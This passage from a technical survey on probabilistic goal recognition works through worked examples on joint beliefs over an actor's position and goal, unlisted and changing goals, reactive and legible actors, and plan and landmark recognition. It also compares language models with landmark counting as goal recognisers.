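| 4 | Left branch | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| 5 | Right branch | 0.21 | 0.85 |
| 6 | Right branch | 0.23 | 0.77 |
| 7 | Right branch | 0.31 | 0.54 |

The correct probability of goal R is 0.5 throughout, since a covered lens provides no evidence. While the camera points left, the belief moves further from 0.5, but the predictions seem to improve because each silence makes the next one more likely under the model. The model gives silence a low probability only when the observer looks where it now expects the actor to be. With a working camera, three silences in a row there would have a probability of 0.014.

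As with the parked cart, the remedy is to add a hidden variable, this time for whether the camera works. This doubles the size of the table. If the observer starts with a 2% probability that the camera is blocked, that probability rises to 5% after the fourth look and 78% after the seventh. The observer could find out faster by pointing the camera at something it knows is there.

### A goal that is not on the list

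Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the listed goals, so if the true goal is missing, the wrong ones get all the probability. *GRAIL* (2026), which presents a recognition method based on imitation learning, describes a closed, known list of goals as the standard formulation in much of the field. Anschel and Keren, for example, assume that the list is finite, is known to the observer and includes the true goal.

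Suppose an actor in an open space moves one cell north, south, east or west at each step. Green is due east and purple due west, but the actor is walking north to an unlisted exit. Under the epsilon-greedy rule with $\epsilon = 0.2$, each step north has a probability of 0.05 under either goal, so the goal belief stays at 50–50. But each step has a surprise of 4.3 bits, compared with the 1.5 bits the model predicts, so $D_t$ rises quickly.

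One remedy is to add a "none of these" hypothesis with a generic model of motion. Lepers and colleagues describe one, a virtual goal under which the actor behaves at random. If the observer gives this hypothesis a prior of 0.1 and assumes that such an actor moves in each direction with probability 0.25, its probability rises to 0.36, 0.74 and 0.93 after one, two and three steps north.

People with unlisted goals don't wander at random, so a generic actor that keeps its direction with probability 0.7 would describe them better than one that moves at random. But it would also better describe someone walking straight to green, so an observer watching such a walk needs eight steps to become 95% sure of green, instead of two with the random actor. Neither version helps if the unlisted goal lies directly beyond green, at least until the actor walks past green.

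An observer that knows no listed goal fits must still find the right one. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (Fu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the list as the task unfolds. A person steers a robot arm with a joystick, and a language model proposes goals that suit the scene, such as opening the oven. The program groups proposals with the same meaning and stops collecting them when those made only once are at most 5% of the total, for example 2 out of 40. It drops these and weights each remaining goal by how often the language model proposed it. It then adjusts the weights according to how closely the person's commands match the movement the robot would make for each goal.

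The program caps each weight at 0.95, so a favoured goal can lose its lead quickly. It also selects no goal if the person's command points more than 90 degrees away from the movement for every goal, and the language model uses that failure in its next proposals. This test is loose, since a command 80 degrees off still passes. In a study with 12 participants, 11 preferred the system to three alternatives, including steering without help. But the robot received every joystick command, so the study doesn't show how well the approach would work with an actor that is often out of sight.

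Adding a goal midway creates a further problem with a joint belief, because the observer needs to know where an actor with that goal would be by now. If the observer has kept its old readings and positions, it can run a filter for the new goal from the beginning and compare it fairly with the others. If it has discarded them, as the recursion allows, it can only guess where the actor would be. Some methods also need new training. *GRAIL* trains a separate policy for each candidate goal, so the amount of training grows in proportion to the number of goals.

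### A goal that changes

When an actor gives up on green and sets off for purple, an observer that assumes a fixed goal gets a block of low values that starts abruptly. The low values stop only after the observer's belief has shifted to purple, which can take a long time. In the corridor example, it takes 20 steps towards purple to cancel the evidence from 20 steps towards green.

The usual remedy is to let probability move between goals during the prediction step:

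$$\bar{j}_t(s, g) = \sum_{g'} P(g \mid g') \sum_{s'} P(s \mid s', g)\; j_{t-1}(s', g')$$

Here $P(g \mid g')$ is the probability that an actor whose goal was $g'$ at the previous step now has goal $g$. With two goals, $\beta = 1$ and a 1% chance of switching at each step, purple becomes the more probable goal after only three steps towards it, however long the actor had been walking towards green.

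Switching also limits how confident the observer can become. With two goals and switching probability $h$, neither can have a probability above $1-h$ just before a reading. If every reading multiplies the odds on a goal by $r$, those odds settle at the value of $x$ where the gain from a reading balances the loss from possible switching:

$$x = r\;\frac{(1-h)\,x + h}{h\,x + 1 - h}$$

The table gives the resulting limits for the two values of $r$ from the corridor example.

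| Chance of switching per step | Limit if each step multiplies the odds by 1.5 | Limit if each step multiplies the odds by 7.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.998 |
| 0.1 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

A switching rate that barely affects the observer's belief about a purposeful actor can prevent the observer from ever becoming sure about an erratic one. Liang and colleagues apply the same idea to goals in continuous space by letting the waypoints in their drone model jump.

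*Trajectory Prediction via Bayesian Intention Inference under Unknown Goals and Kinematics* (Yin, Lu and Mou, 2025) combines goal switching with an unknown rationality parameter, which the program learns separately for each goal. In 500 simulated trials, a target crossed a grid of 101 by 81 points with candidate goals around the edge. It changed its goal at steps 50 and 100. The prediction error is the average distance between the predicted and actual future paths.

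| Observer's assumptions | Average probability of the true goal | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed goal, fixed rationality | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| Fixed goal, learned rationality | 0.14 | 0.42 |
| Changing goal, fixed rationality | 0.17 | 0.54 |
| Changing goal, learned rationality | 0.23 | 0.11 |

Either improvement alone helped the goal belief but made the predicted paths worse, while the two together improved both. Worse predictions after fixing one fault therefore don't show that the fix was wrong, since a second fault may remain. The test suited the full method, because the simulated targets followed the Boltzmann-type rule it assumes. Also, the fixed rationality value was 20, while the true values ranged from 0 to 100.

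### Misjudged rationality and hidden costs

In two of Yin and colleagues' detailed examples, an observer that allows for goal changes has the wrong rationality parameter. When the parameter was set to 10 and the true value was 50, the observer was slow to recognise a new goal. When it was set to 80 and the true value was 20, the observer was overconfident, and its belief about the goal swung sharply from one step to the next.

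Suppose an actor in the corridor takes the better step towards purple only 60% of the time, but the observer assumes 88%. In about 9% of five-step runs, the actor takes at least four steps the wrong way. After four wrong steps and one right one, the observer gives green a probability of 0.998, when the correct probability is 0.77. The mismatch shows up over a longer run, because the actor turns back on about 40% of steps, while the observer expects 12%.

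The pattern of low values depends on their cause. An erratic actor produces them throughout its journey, in no particular direction. If the goal is unlisted, they point in a consistent direction, and if the goal has changed, they begin suddenly. If the actor is avoiding something the observer doesn't know about, they cluster around one place, where other actors produce them too.

Assuming a less rational actor won't correct this last pattern. Suppose a green-bound actor avoids a wet floor by taking four steps that look like steps towards purple. The observer gives purple a probability of 0.9997 with $\beta = 1$ and 0.83 with $\beta = 0.2$. Lowering $\beta$ makes the observer less confident, but it still favours the wrong goal, and will do so for everyone who avoids that floor. The observer needs to model the cost itself, either by tracking a behaviour type, as Zhang, Huang and colleagues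 do, or by revising its map where several actors have made the same detour.

### Actors that react to the observer

Zhang and colleagues leave actors that react to the observer for future work, but the recursion can accommodate them with one change. The observer's state has to enter the actor's transition model:

$$\bar{j}_t(s, g) = \sum_{s'} P(s \mid s', g, u_{t-1})\; j_{t-1}(s', g)$$

This change adds no hidden variables, because the observer knows its own state, so the table stays the same size. The observer's choice of move still cancels out of the update, as long as it depends only on the record. However, the change isn't enough for an actor with a memory. If the actor saw the observer five steps ago and is still hiding, its state has to include what it remembers.

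In the fork example, suppose the observer stands in plain sight by the left branch. An actor bound for L now stays at the fork with probability 0.6, goes left with probability 0.3 and goes right with probability 0.1. An actor bound for R behaves as before. Detecting nothing on the left should raise the probability of goal R only to 0.547, because an L-bound actor may be waiting at the fork for the observer to leave. An observer whose model omits this reaction still computes 0.673. It also treats staying at the fork as neutral, although an L-bound actor is now three times as likely to stay there as an R-bound one.

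The reaction also makes the view less valuable. Watching the left branch openly gives an expected sum of squares of 0.518, compared with 0.611 when the actor doesn't react. A planner that ignores the reaction will overvalue conspicuous positions. To avoid this, the planner has to predict the actor's movement separately for each position the observer might take.

An observer can also use reactions to its advantage. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, have a robot steer a person towards "critical decision points", states in which people with different goals would act differently. They measure how far the predicted actions disagree by

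$$M(s) = \sum_{i<j} D\big(\bar{\pi}_{g_i}(\cdot \mid s),\; \bar{\pi}_{g_j}(\cdot \mid s)\big)$$

where $\bar{\pi}_{g}$ gives the probabilities of the person's next action under goal $g$, and $D$ is a distance between two distributions. In the original fork example, with half the sum of the absolute differences as the distance, the disagreement is 0.6 at the fork and zero in either branch. Finding the actor at the fork reveals nothing about its goal, but its next move from there does.

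In their cooking task, a person and a robot take turns preparing one of 30 dishes, and only the person knows which. The robot does jobs that many recipes share, such as fetching common ingredients, and leaves the person the steps that distinguish the recipes, such as putting kale into a pan for stew or a bowl for salad. Recipes take 18.7 steps on average. In simulation, the pair needed 0.70 extra steps with this method, compared with 7.02 when the robot maximised information gain and 11.0 with a method that infers goals without steering the person. A version that ignored earlier actions needed 9.46, so what counts as a decision point depends heavily on what has already happened.

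The simulated people followed recipe models like those used to train the robot's goal predictor, and one of the researchers played the person in both real-robot demonstrations. The results therefore don't show how reliably the robot could steer people with their own habits. The general algorithm, as printed, adds $M$ to each option's score and picks the option with the lowest score, which would steer people away from decision points. Subtracting $M$ instead corrects this.

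### Actors that make their goals plain

A cooperative actor may move in a way that helps the observer recognise its goal early, which researchers call legible behaviour. Persiani and Hellström (2026), in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, score a plan by how close it brings the observer to certainty about the true goal, averaged over the plan's steps. An actor that wants early recognition can give the first steps more weight. In their tests, more legible plans were generally less efficient, and the researchers had to add a term to balance legibility and efficiency.

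The actor also needs to know how the observer will interpret its plan, which may differ from how the actor describes the task. The observer can also misjudge how the actor plans. Suppose an efficient actor bound for green would begin by veering left with probability 0.15, and a legible one with probability 0.8. An actor bound for purple would do so with probability 0.05 in both cases. If the actor veers left, the probability of green rises from 0.5 to 0.94 for an observer that expects legible behaviour, but only to 0.75 for one that expects efficiency. An observer that wrongly expects efficiency will still favour the right goal, but it will commit more slowly and record an unexpectedly low $c_t$.

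Lepers and colleagues plan legible behaviour for an actor whose observer sees only part of what happens. The actor's planning state combines its actual state with the observer's current belief, and its reward rises as that belief gets closer to the truth. The actor may therefore choose a route where the observer can see it. With a different reward, the actor can instead aim to appear purposeful, by keeping low the probability the observer assigns to the hypothesis that it is acting randomly.

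To plan movements that help the observer infer its goal, the actor must know which readings the observer has received, which is realistic if the sensor is predictable. The observer is passive, so the actor doesn't have to guess where the observer will move next. The observer assumes that the actor is only pursuing a task, so its model of the actor is wrong whenever the actor changes course to help it. An actor can also use similar planning to hide its goal, so an observer that suspects concealment should put less trust in evidence that looks clear.

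### Changing the actor's surroundings

The observer can also alter the environment so that routes to different goals separate sooner. *Active Goal Recognition Design* (Gall, Ruml and Keren, 2021) gives the example of a toddler running towards either a sandpit or a dangerous slide, which lie in the same direction. A caregiver who steps into the middle of the path forces the child to go left or right, which reveals the goal while there is still time to intervene.

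Earlier researchers designing environments for goal recognition changed the environment before the actor set out, aiming to shorten the longest stretch of a plan that could still lead to more than one goal. Gall and colleagues show that this worst-case measure can overlook useful changes, because a change that reveals one goal early may not improve the worst case among the other goals. They also consider the expected fraction of the plan that the actor completes before its goal is clear. In one example, the observer can remove either of two paths. Removing the first lowers this fraction from 2/3 to 1/3 for the goal it affects, and removing the second lowers it from 1/2 to 1/4, so if the goals are equally likely, the observer should start with the first path.

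Timing matters too, because the actor keeps moving while the observer works. In a grid example, blocking the nearest cell of a corridor would reveal the goal soonest, but the actor would enter that cell before the observer could reach it, so it is better to block a cell farther along. The planner finds such choices by searching a tree that alternates between the observer's changes and the actor's moves. It takes the best available change and averages over the actor's possible moves. It assumes that the actor is equally likely to follow any of the optimal plans to its goal. If three of the four optimal plans for green begin with a step north, but only one of the four for purple does, then a step north triples the odds that the goal is green rather than purple.

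The actor in this model is unaware of the observer, but the observer's actions still affect the actor's route. The observer therefore has to recompute the actor model after each change, or it will mistake a forced detour for evidence about the goal. Gall and colleagues rule out changes that would raise the lowest cost of reaching any goal, so the caregiver may redirect the child but not delay her. They also assume the observer sees every move immediately. An observer with a limited view would not know whether the actor had already passed the place it planned to block, and would have to estimate that from its joint belief before deciding whether going there was worthwhile.

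## Comparison with plan recognition

Plan recognition looks for plans that would explain a list of the actor's actions, and it usually doesn't track where the actor is. Researchers developed it for problems such as cooking, computer intrusion and package delivery, where the hard part is working out how the actions fit together.

Early systems matched observed actions against a plan library, a collection of recipes for each goal. A library can include habits that no rule about efficiency would predict. However, someone has to write it, and Masters and Sardina (2019) point out in *Cost-Based Goal Recognition in Navigational Domains* that a person can cross a city by an unlimited number of routes. Libraries also handle combined goals poorly, because separate recipes for dinner and laundry don't show how someone would do both at once.

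### Plans with and without the observations

Ramírez and Geffner (2010), in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, replaced the library with a planner, a program that finds a sequence of actions that lead from a starting situation to a goal. The planner needs a list of facts that may be true and, for each action, the facts it requires and the facts it changes.

For each goal $G$, they run the planner twice. One run finds the cheapest plan that contains the observed actions $O$ in the right order, with cost $c(G,O)$. The other finds the cheapest plan that does not contain them, with cost $c(G,\bar O)$. A sigmoid, an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, turns the difference into a probability:

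$$P(O \mid G) = \frac{1}{1+e^{\beta\,\Delta}}, \qquad \Delta = c(G,O) - c(G,\bar O)$$

Bayes' rule then combines this with the prior for each goal. The parameter $\beta$ again sets how strongly the actor prefers cheap plans.

Suppose an actor on an open grid can move north, south, east or west at a cost of 1. Green is four cells north of the start and purple is four cells east. The observer sees the actor's first step, which is north.

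| | Green | Purple |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest plan with that step | 4 | 6 |
| Cheapest plan without it | 6 | 4 |
| Cost difference | −2 | 2 |
| $P(O \mid G)$ at $\beta = 1$ | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Probability of the goal, from equal priors | 0.88 | 0.12 |

If purple is instead four cells north and four east of the start, the step north lies on a shortest route to both goals, so a method that only checked whether the actor was being efficient couldn't choose between them. But an actor heading for purple could just as well have gone east first, so the cost difference for purple is 0 and the likelihood of the step north is 0.5. The step is more likely if the goal is green, so the probability of green is 0.64.

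The formula compares only the lowest-cost plan that fits the observations with the lowest-cost plan that doesn't. If four plans for a goal tie for the lowest cost and one of them fits the observations, the cost difference is zero and the likelihood is 0.5. An actor choosing among the four at random would produce those observations only a quarter of the time. Ramírez and Geffner acknowledge this, and say the approximation is reasonable when low-cost plans are much more likely than high-cost ones and the best plans are unique or differ in cost.

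They tested the method in six domains. In one, an actor stacks lettered blocks to spell one of 20 words, so each problem requires 40 planner runs. With half the actions observed, a planner that guarantees an optimal plan took 1,423 seconds per problem on their 2010 hardware, and the true word was always among those rated most likely. A fast planner that stops at the first plan it finds took 53 seconds, but the true word was among those rated most likely only 54% of the time. A suboptimal plan for one goal makes that goal look less likely than it is, so using a faster planner can distort the probabilities.

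The method assumes that actions have predictable effects and that both agents know the full starting situation. In 2011 the same researchers extended it to actors with incomplete information.

### Erratic actors

With the sigmoid, wandering can raise the probability of the goal that already fits better. Suppose the cost difference is 0 for green and 2 for purple, so at $\beta = 1$ the probability of green is 0.81. The actor then walks in a circle, which adds 4 to both differences. Green's probability rises to 0.88, although the circle was equally pointless for both goals. The sigmoid compresses the gap between goals when one of them fits well, and the extra cost moves both goals to a part of the curve with less compression.

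*Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents* (Masters and Sardina, 2019) proves that this happens whenever the extra cost is the same for every goal. In one of its examples, an actor zigzags between three goals. At $\beta = 1$, the formula gives one goal a probability of 0.98 and, several steps later, gives another goal more than 0.99.

Their remedy replaces the sigmoid with a plain exponential, $e^{-\beta\Delta}$, and lowers $\beta$ as the actor's behaviour becomes less efficient for every goal:

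$$\beta = \left(\max_g \frac{\text{cheapest cost of reaching } g}{\text{cheapest cost of reaching } g \text{ given the observations}}\right)^{\gamma}$$

If both goals were originally 8 steps away, the circle raises the number of steps to green from 8 to 12. With $\gamma = 2$, $\beta$ falls from 1 to 0.44, and green's probability falls from 0.88 to 0.71. The formula changes the confidence but never the ranking of the goals. An observer that infers $\beta$ along with the goal becomes less certain for a similar reason, but the amount comes from Bayes' rule rather than a chosen exponent.

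### Recognising a destination from two locations

For an actor moving along paths, most of this planning is unnecessary. Masters and Sardina's study of navigation shows that the cheapest cost of reaching the goal can replace the cost of the plan that avoids the observations. This takes less than half the time and gives the same result in all but one special case. If the actor started at $s_0$ and is now at $n$, the difference becomes

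$$\Delta = (\text{cost of the path so far}) + c(n,g) - c(s_0,g)$$

The cost of the path so far is the same for every goal, so the observer can rank the goals using only the starting point and the current location. In the paper's example, a security system at an airport doesn't need to follow a passenger who stops for coffee and a newspaper. It can calculate the goal probabilities for every location in advance and look them up after a single sighting.

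Masters and Sardina also calculate a radius around each goal within which that goal is certain to be the most probable. For two equally likely goals $g$ and $h$, and costs that are the same in both directions, the triangle inequality gives a radius of

$$r = \frac{c(g,h) + c(s_0,g) - c(s_0,h)}{2}$$

If the goals are 10 apart and the start is 8 from $g$ and 12 from $h$, the radius around $g$ is 3. A guard who wants this guarantee could watch only that area. However, an actor walking straight to $g$ has covered five of its eight steps by the time it enters the area, and $g$ may already be the more likely goal when the actor is farther out.

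The saving is greater for robots that move continuously. *Real-time goal recognition using approximations in Euclidean space* (2023) notes that planning a collision-free path within a robot's physical limits can take many minutes for one observation and one goal. Its method uses Euclidean (straight-line) distance, so it needs no planner while the robot is moving.

### Cost differences from occasional sightings

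The passive rule in the 2025 experiments of Zhang and colleagues is a version of this path method that doesn't need a known start. The observer keeps a running cost difference for each goal, starting at zero. When it sees the actor at $o_t$, having last seen it at $o'$, it makes the update

$$\Delta(g) \leftarrow \Delta(g) + c(o_t,g) + \text{steps}(o',o_t) - c(o',g)$$

where $\text{steps}(o',o_t)$ is the number of steps between the two sightings. The sigmoid then gives the goal probabilities. Until the first sighting, the goal belief stays at the prior.

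When we add up these updates, every sighting between the first and the last cancels out. The total is the elapsed time, plus the distance from the last sighting to the goal, minus the distance from the first sighting to the goal. If an actor in the 15-cell corridor walks from cell 7 to cell 2 and back to cell 7, the method rates green at cell 0 and purple at cell 14 equally. An observer that allows for a change of goal would favour purple.

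The method also has the sigmoid's odd effect that unnecessary steps can make a goal more probable. Suppose the observer sees the actor at cell 7 and then at cell 9. At $\beta = 1$, purple gets a probability of 0.965 if the actor took two steps and 0.980 if it took four. If the observer was looking elsewhere between the sightings, a joint belief with the Boltzmann rule and the same $\beta$, for an actor that steps left or right, gives purple 0.982 in both cases.

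### The fork example with silence ignored

The adapted method treats an empty view as missing data. The next table shows how much this matters in the fork example. Both observers use the same actor model and sensor as before, and differ only in that one skips the correction when its view is empty.

| Readings | Goal R from the joint belief | Goal R with silence ignored |
|---|---|---|
| Silence on the left | 0.673 | 0.500 |
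| Silence on the left, then a detection on the right | 0.857 | 0.829 |
| Silence on the left, then silence on the right | 0.422 | 0.500 |
| Silence on the left four times | 0.869 | 0.500 |

Once the sensor detects the actor, the two observers nearly agree. Until then, the observer that ignores non-detections learns nothing, however long it watches. After one look to the left, an observer that uses non-detections and names the likelier goal is right 72.5% of the time. One that ignores them and guesses when it detects nothing is right 61% of the time.

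Failing to see the agent is most informative when sightings are rare. This is consistent with the joint belief doing better when Zhang and colleagues applied both rules to the same observations.

Planning-based methods also usually treat observations as fact. In the fork example, an actor can't leave a branch after entering it, so no plan for L includes the right branch. Ramírez and Geffner's formula would therefore give R a probability of 1 after a detection on the right. The correct value is 0.857, because the sensor and the actor can both make mistakes. Sohrabi and colleagues (2016) extended the planning approach to noisy and missing observations by adding weights for them.

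### Whether using silence takes exponentially more work

Zhang and colleagues write that passive methods could also use missing observations, but would need an exponentially large model to do so. They don't show a calculation. The claim is true of a method that lists every path the actor might have taken, since the number of paths multiplies at every step. But a method based on planning doesn't have to list them.

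For movement on a grid, the observer can keep a set of states the actor could be in. At each step it adds the states the actor could reach next and removes those it can see are empty. For each goal, it finds the lowest-cost plan consistent with the elapsed time and all the empty views. On the 20-by-20 grid, this set has at most 1,600 states, compared with 4,800 entries in the joint belief for three goals.

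Suppose an actor starts at cell 7 of the corridor and can step either way or stay put, each at a cost of 1. For four steps, a perfect camera shows that cells 0 to 6 are empty. If the goal is purple, the actor may have walked to cell 11, so the cost difference is 0. If the goal is green, the actor has wasted at least four steps, so the difference is 4. At $\beta = 1$, the sigmoid gives purple a probability of 0.965, without any sighting of the actor after the start.

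To handle an imperfect sensor, the observer only needs to add a penalty to each state, equal to the negative logarithm of the probability of the sensor reading in that state, and keep the lowest total for each state. The calculation has the same structure as the joint belief update, except that it keeps only the best path into each state instead of summing over all paths. The amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of steps.

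Comparing only the most probable explanations reduces accuracy. In the fork example, after silence on the left, the most probable explanation under L is that the actor is still at the fork, and under R that it is in the right branch. Comparing only these two gives R a probability of 0.778. The correct value is 0.673, because L's other explanations together make up more than half of its total probability.

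In domains described by facts and actions, the planner would need a clock to connect each empty view with what the actor was doing at the time. Ramírez and Geffner argue that attaching times to every action and state is likely to perform poorly over long periods. But tracking the joint belief is no easier in these domains. In one of their test domains, a hacker attacks up to 20 machines, with nine possible actions on each. If the state records which of these 180 actions the hacker has performed, it could have up to $2^{180}$ values, or about $10^{54}$. The fast planner took four to six seconds per problem in this domain, and the true goal was always among the most likely.

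The 2026 framework of Zhang, Ip and colleagues suggests an option that needs less computation. It calculates the probability that an observer would see some of a plan's actions and miss others, assuming a fixed probability of detecting each action. The standard method for calculating this avoids listing every way of matching the observations to the plan. A designer could make the detection probability depend on where the observer was looking when each action would have happened. Seeing nothing would then be evidence against plans whose actions the observer should have seen, though the observer would still have to find enough plausible plans for each goal.

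### Counting landmarks

Shvo and McIlraith's observer planned its tests around landmarks, the facts that must be true at some point in every plan for a goal. In *Landmark-Based Approaches for Goal Recognition as Planning*, Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi (2019) use landmarks for passive recognition. They extract the landmarks for each goal once, then score each goal by the fraction already achieved, which avoids running a planner for every goal.

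In their example, an actor is stacking lettered blocks to spell RED, BED or SAD. The observer sees it take block E off block A and put it on block D. Some landmarks were true at the start, and the two actions achieve others. If an observed landmark requires an earlier one, the program counts both, which helps when some actions are missing from the record. The actor has now achieved 6 of 10 landmarks for RED, 5 of 10 for BED and 5 of 11 for SAD, so the program picks RED.

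The scores of 60%, 50% and 45% are not probabilities, and they don't measure how much more likely RED is than BED. They also depend on what was true at the start. Pereira and colleagues address part of this with a second version that gives more weight to landmarks that few goals share.

Landmark counting suits tasks with many necessary steps. It is nearly useless on an open grid, because an actor can go around any cell between its start and its goal. In a building, doors and corridors that everyone must use can serve as landmarks, but seeing no one at such a door never changes the score.

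### Recognising tasks made of smaller tasks

Zhang, Ip and colleagues return to the kind of structure that plan libraries contained, but describe it with rules for breaking a task into smaller ones. Their model generates observations in three stages. The actor chooses how to break down its task, preferring cheaper ways. It then carries out the resulting actions in a random order that respects their requirements. Finally, the observer sees what the actor has done so far, without knowing how much of the plan that is. For a plan $\pi$, the probability of observations $o$ is

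$$P(o \mid \pi) = \sum_{t=0}^{|\pi|} P(t \text{ actions done} \mid \pi)\; P(o \mid \text{first } t \text{ actions})$$

This sum covers every point the actor may have reached in a plan, just as the joint belief covers every position the actor may have reached.

Adding up every plan would take too long, so the program uses one plan that fits the observations and one unconstrained plan for each goal, much as Ramírez and Geffner do. It also considers only five candidate goals. The main test involved meals with up to three courses, which gave more than 1,000 possible goals. The next table shows how often each method found the true goal when given every action up to a certain point. The older method returns a single goal without a probability.

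| Share of plan observed | Older method (%) | New method, first choice (%) | New method, top three (%) | Among the five candidates (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6.0 | 10.5 | 19.8 | 22.3 |
| 40% | 32.6 | 44.0 | 71.8 | 72.9 |
| 60% | 80.9 | 75.5 | 97.4 | 99.8 |
| 80% | 91.5 | 80.3 | 96.3 | 100.0 |

The new method's first choice was better than the older method's answer early in the plan and worse later. Comparing its top three goals with the older method's single answer favors the new method, although a short list might well be more useful to a robot assistant than one wrong guess. At the 20% mark, the main limit was the choice of candidates, since the true goal was among the five in only 22.3% of problems and later calculations could not recover a missing goal. The new method took an average of 23.9 seconds per problem, compared with 5.1 seconds for the older one.

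Removing a random fifth of the actions almost eliminated the early advantage. At the 20% point, the newer method's first choice was right 4.9% of the time, compared with 4.0% for the older method. At the 80% point, it was right 66.0% of the time, compared with 86.0% for the older method.

The older method is fragile when the actor does something irrelevant. Zhang, Ip and colleagues took a record of someone making spaghetti carbonara and inserted one action, adding milk to a second pan. The older method inferred that the person was also making vanilla pudding. When the inserted action was instead adding spaghetti to a third pan, it found no explanation. Their own model allows for irrelevant actions, but they had no planner that could insert them, so they could not test this.

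### Test sets made by planners

Zhang, Ip and colleagues partly blame the test data for the new method's weaker late results. The data came from a planner that searches for optimal plans, and this favours recognisers that assume actors always follow such plans.

Abdelwahed, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2026) investigate a related problem in *Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation*. Standard test sets usually contain one plan per goal, from a particular kind of planner, so a recogniser may do well on that plan but fail on another that is just as good. They generated five plans for each goal and measured the share from which a landmark recogniser identified the goal. In one block-stacking problem with half the actions removed, it identified the goal from only one of the five plans.

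The next table shows the average precision, which is the share of the recogniser's chosen goals that were correct. In the last column, a goal counts as recognised only if the program identified it from all five plans.

| Actions observed | No minimum number of plans (%) | All five plans required (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81 | 13 |
| 50% | 91 | 54 |
| 100% | 95 | 93 |

Abdelwahed and colleagues interpret the drop as planner bias, but at least two other things contribute to it. First, getting five problems right is harder than getting one right. A recogniser with an independent 60% chance on each plan would recognise all five only 8% of the time. Second, each record loses a different random set of actions, so a failure may come from an unlucky gap rather than an unfamiliar plan. Precision hardly falls when the records are complete and only the plans differ, although a complete plan often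 makes the goal obvious. Generating several records from the same plan, with different gaps, would separate the effect of the gaps from the effect of the plan.

The same concern applies to tests of the joint belief. If every simulated actor in a grid world uses the same path-finding program, how the program breaks ties between equally short routes becomes a clue that real actors wouldn't provide.

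### Language models as recognisers

A language model can attempt goal recognition without a planner or a plan library, using what it has learned about how people and machines do things. Gusmão and colleagues gave four models a description of the domain, the starting situation, the possible goals and the observed actions. Each model had to score every goal and return the highest-scoring ones. The researchers compared the models with landmark counting on problems about stacking blocks, student activities on a campus, deliveries and dock-worker robots.

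Accuracy in the table is the share of problems in which the true goal was among those returned. Precision also penalises returning extra goals.

| Recogniser | Accuracy / precision with 10% of actions (%) | Accuracy / precision with all actions (%) | Seconds per problem with all actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark counting | 44.8 / 39.4 | 98.8 / 89.1 | 2.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67.3 / 27.6 | 96.9 / 94.2 | 97.5 |
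| GPT-5.4 | 47.3 / 14.9 | 78.5 / 66.3 | 14.8 |
| GPT-4o | 44.3 / 16.4 | 44.8 / 32.1 | 9.4 |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 3.0 / 3.0 | 24.5 / 23.9 | 597.9 |

GPT-OSS had the highest accuracy with few observations, partly because it returned 4.9 goals on average, compared with 1.3 for landmark counting. It returned fewer goals as it saw more actions, and with complete records it had the highest precision. GPT-4o was about as accurate as landmark counting with 10% of the actions, but barely improved when given all of them. Qwen often returned nothing. Qwen and GPT-OSS ran on a local machine with an old graphics card, so their times would be much shorter on better hardware.

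These results don't show what language models can do now, because newer models have since replaced GPT-5.4, which was OpenAI's strongest at the time. The prompt also required the scores before the explanation, which may have prevented some models from using their reasoning. Gusmão and colleagues found that GPT-4o's explanations often contradicted its scores. For example, it said no goal mentioned a certain block when several did. An observer that needs calibrated probabilities would have to check such scores against known outcomes before using them in a joint belief.

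### Choosing between the methods

The table compares the joint belief with the two main forms of plan recognition in their usual versions.

| | Joint belief | Recognition by planning | Landmark counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it needs | Actor model, observation model, observer's trajectory | Description of actions and their costs | Description of actions |
| Starting situation | Can be uncertain | Usually known | Usually known |
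| Not seeing the actor | Counts as evidence | Usually ignored | Ignored |
| World with many interacting facts | Table quickly becomes too large | Often manageable | Fast once the program has the landmarks |
| Work | One pass through the table per step | Two planner runs per goal, or stored distances for paths | One extraction per problem, then counting |
| Explanation it can offer | Where the actor probably is under each goal | A complete plan for each goal | Which necessary steps the actor has completed |

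Plan recognition is the better choice when the observer receives a reliable record of actions and any gaps in it are unrelated to the goal. A help system that logs every command a user types doesn't need a distribution over positions, but it does need a model of which commands lead to which results. A person can also check the inferred plan. If a recogniser infers that someone is making soup, it can list the remaining steps, and a cook can point out any that are wrong. The observer can get a similar explanation from the joint belief by tracing the most probable path to each goal, but only if it stores the extra information this requires.

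The joint belief works better when the actor is often out of sight, especially if the observer can choose where to look. A planner can identify where looking would distinguish between the goals, as in Shvo and McIlraith's tests. But to choose between a likely sighting and an informative one, the observer needs the probability of each.

Ramírez and Geffner's comparison uses the same remaining distances as the Boltzmann rule, so one set of planner runs can also supply the actor model for a joint belief. For tasks with a fixed order of steps, the designer can include the current step in the actor's state. With 10 recipes of 20 steps each, on an open 10-by-10 grid with four headings, the belief table has 80,000 entries, which a computer can update easily. If the cook may do the 20 steps in any order, each recipe has about a million combinations of finished and unfinished steps, and the table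 would need more than four billion entries. The observer would then have to sample plausible plans for each recipe and weight them using its readings, including the empty ones.

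## Inferring what the actor believes as well as what it wants

If a person walks towards a café without knowing it is closed, an observer that assumes they do know will infer that they have some other goal. To avoid this mistake, the observer has to infer what the actor believes as well as what it wants.

The general method, inverse planning, works out which goals and beliefs would have made an agent's actions sensible. This reverses ordinary planning, which starts from a goal and some beliefs and works out what to do. The closely related method of inverse reinforcement learning infers the rewards an agent is pursuing from its actions. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) treats the two methods as equivalent in this setting.

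### The joint belief when everything is visible

Suppose the observer sees the actor's exact state at every step. Each reading then has probability 1 for one state and 0 for all the others, so the correction step removes every entry that puts the actor anywhere else. One number per goal remains, and the update of Zhang and colleagues shrinks to

$$b_t(g) \propto P(s_t \mid s_{t-1}, g)\; b_{t-1}(g)$$

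If every action has a predictable effect and no two actions lead to the same state, the transition probability is simply the probability of the action. Multiplying over all the steps gives

$$P(g \mid a_1, \dots, a_t) \propto P(g) \prod_{k=1}^{t} P(a_k \mid s_{k-1}, g)$$

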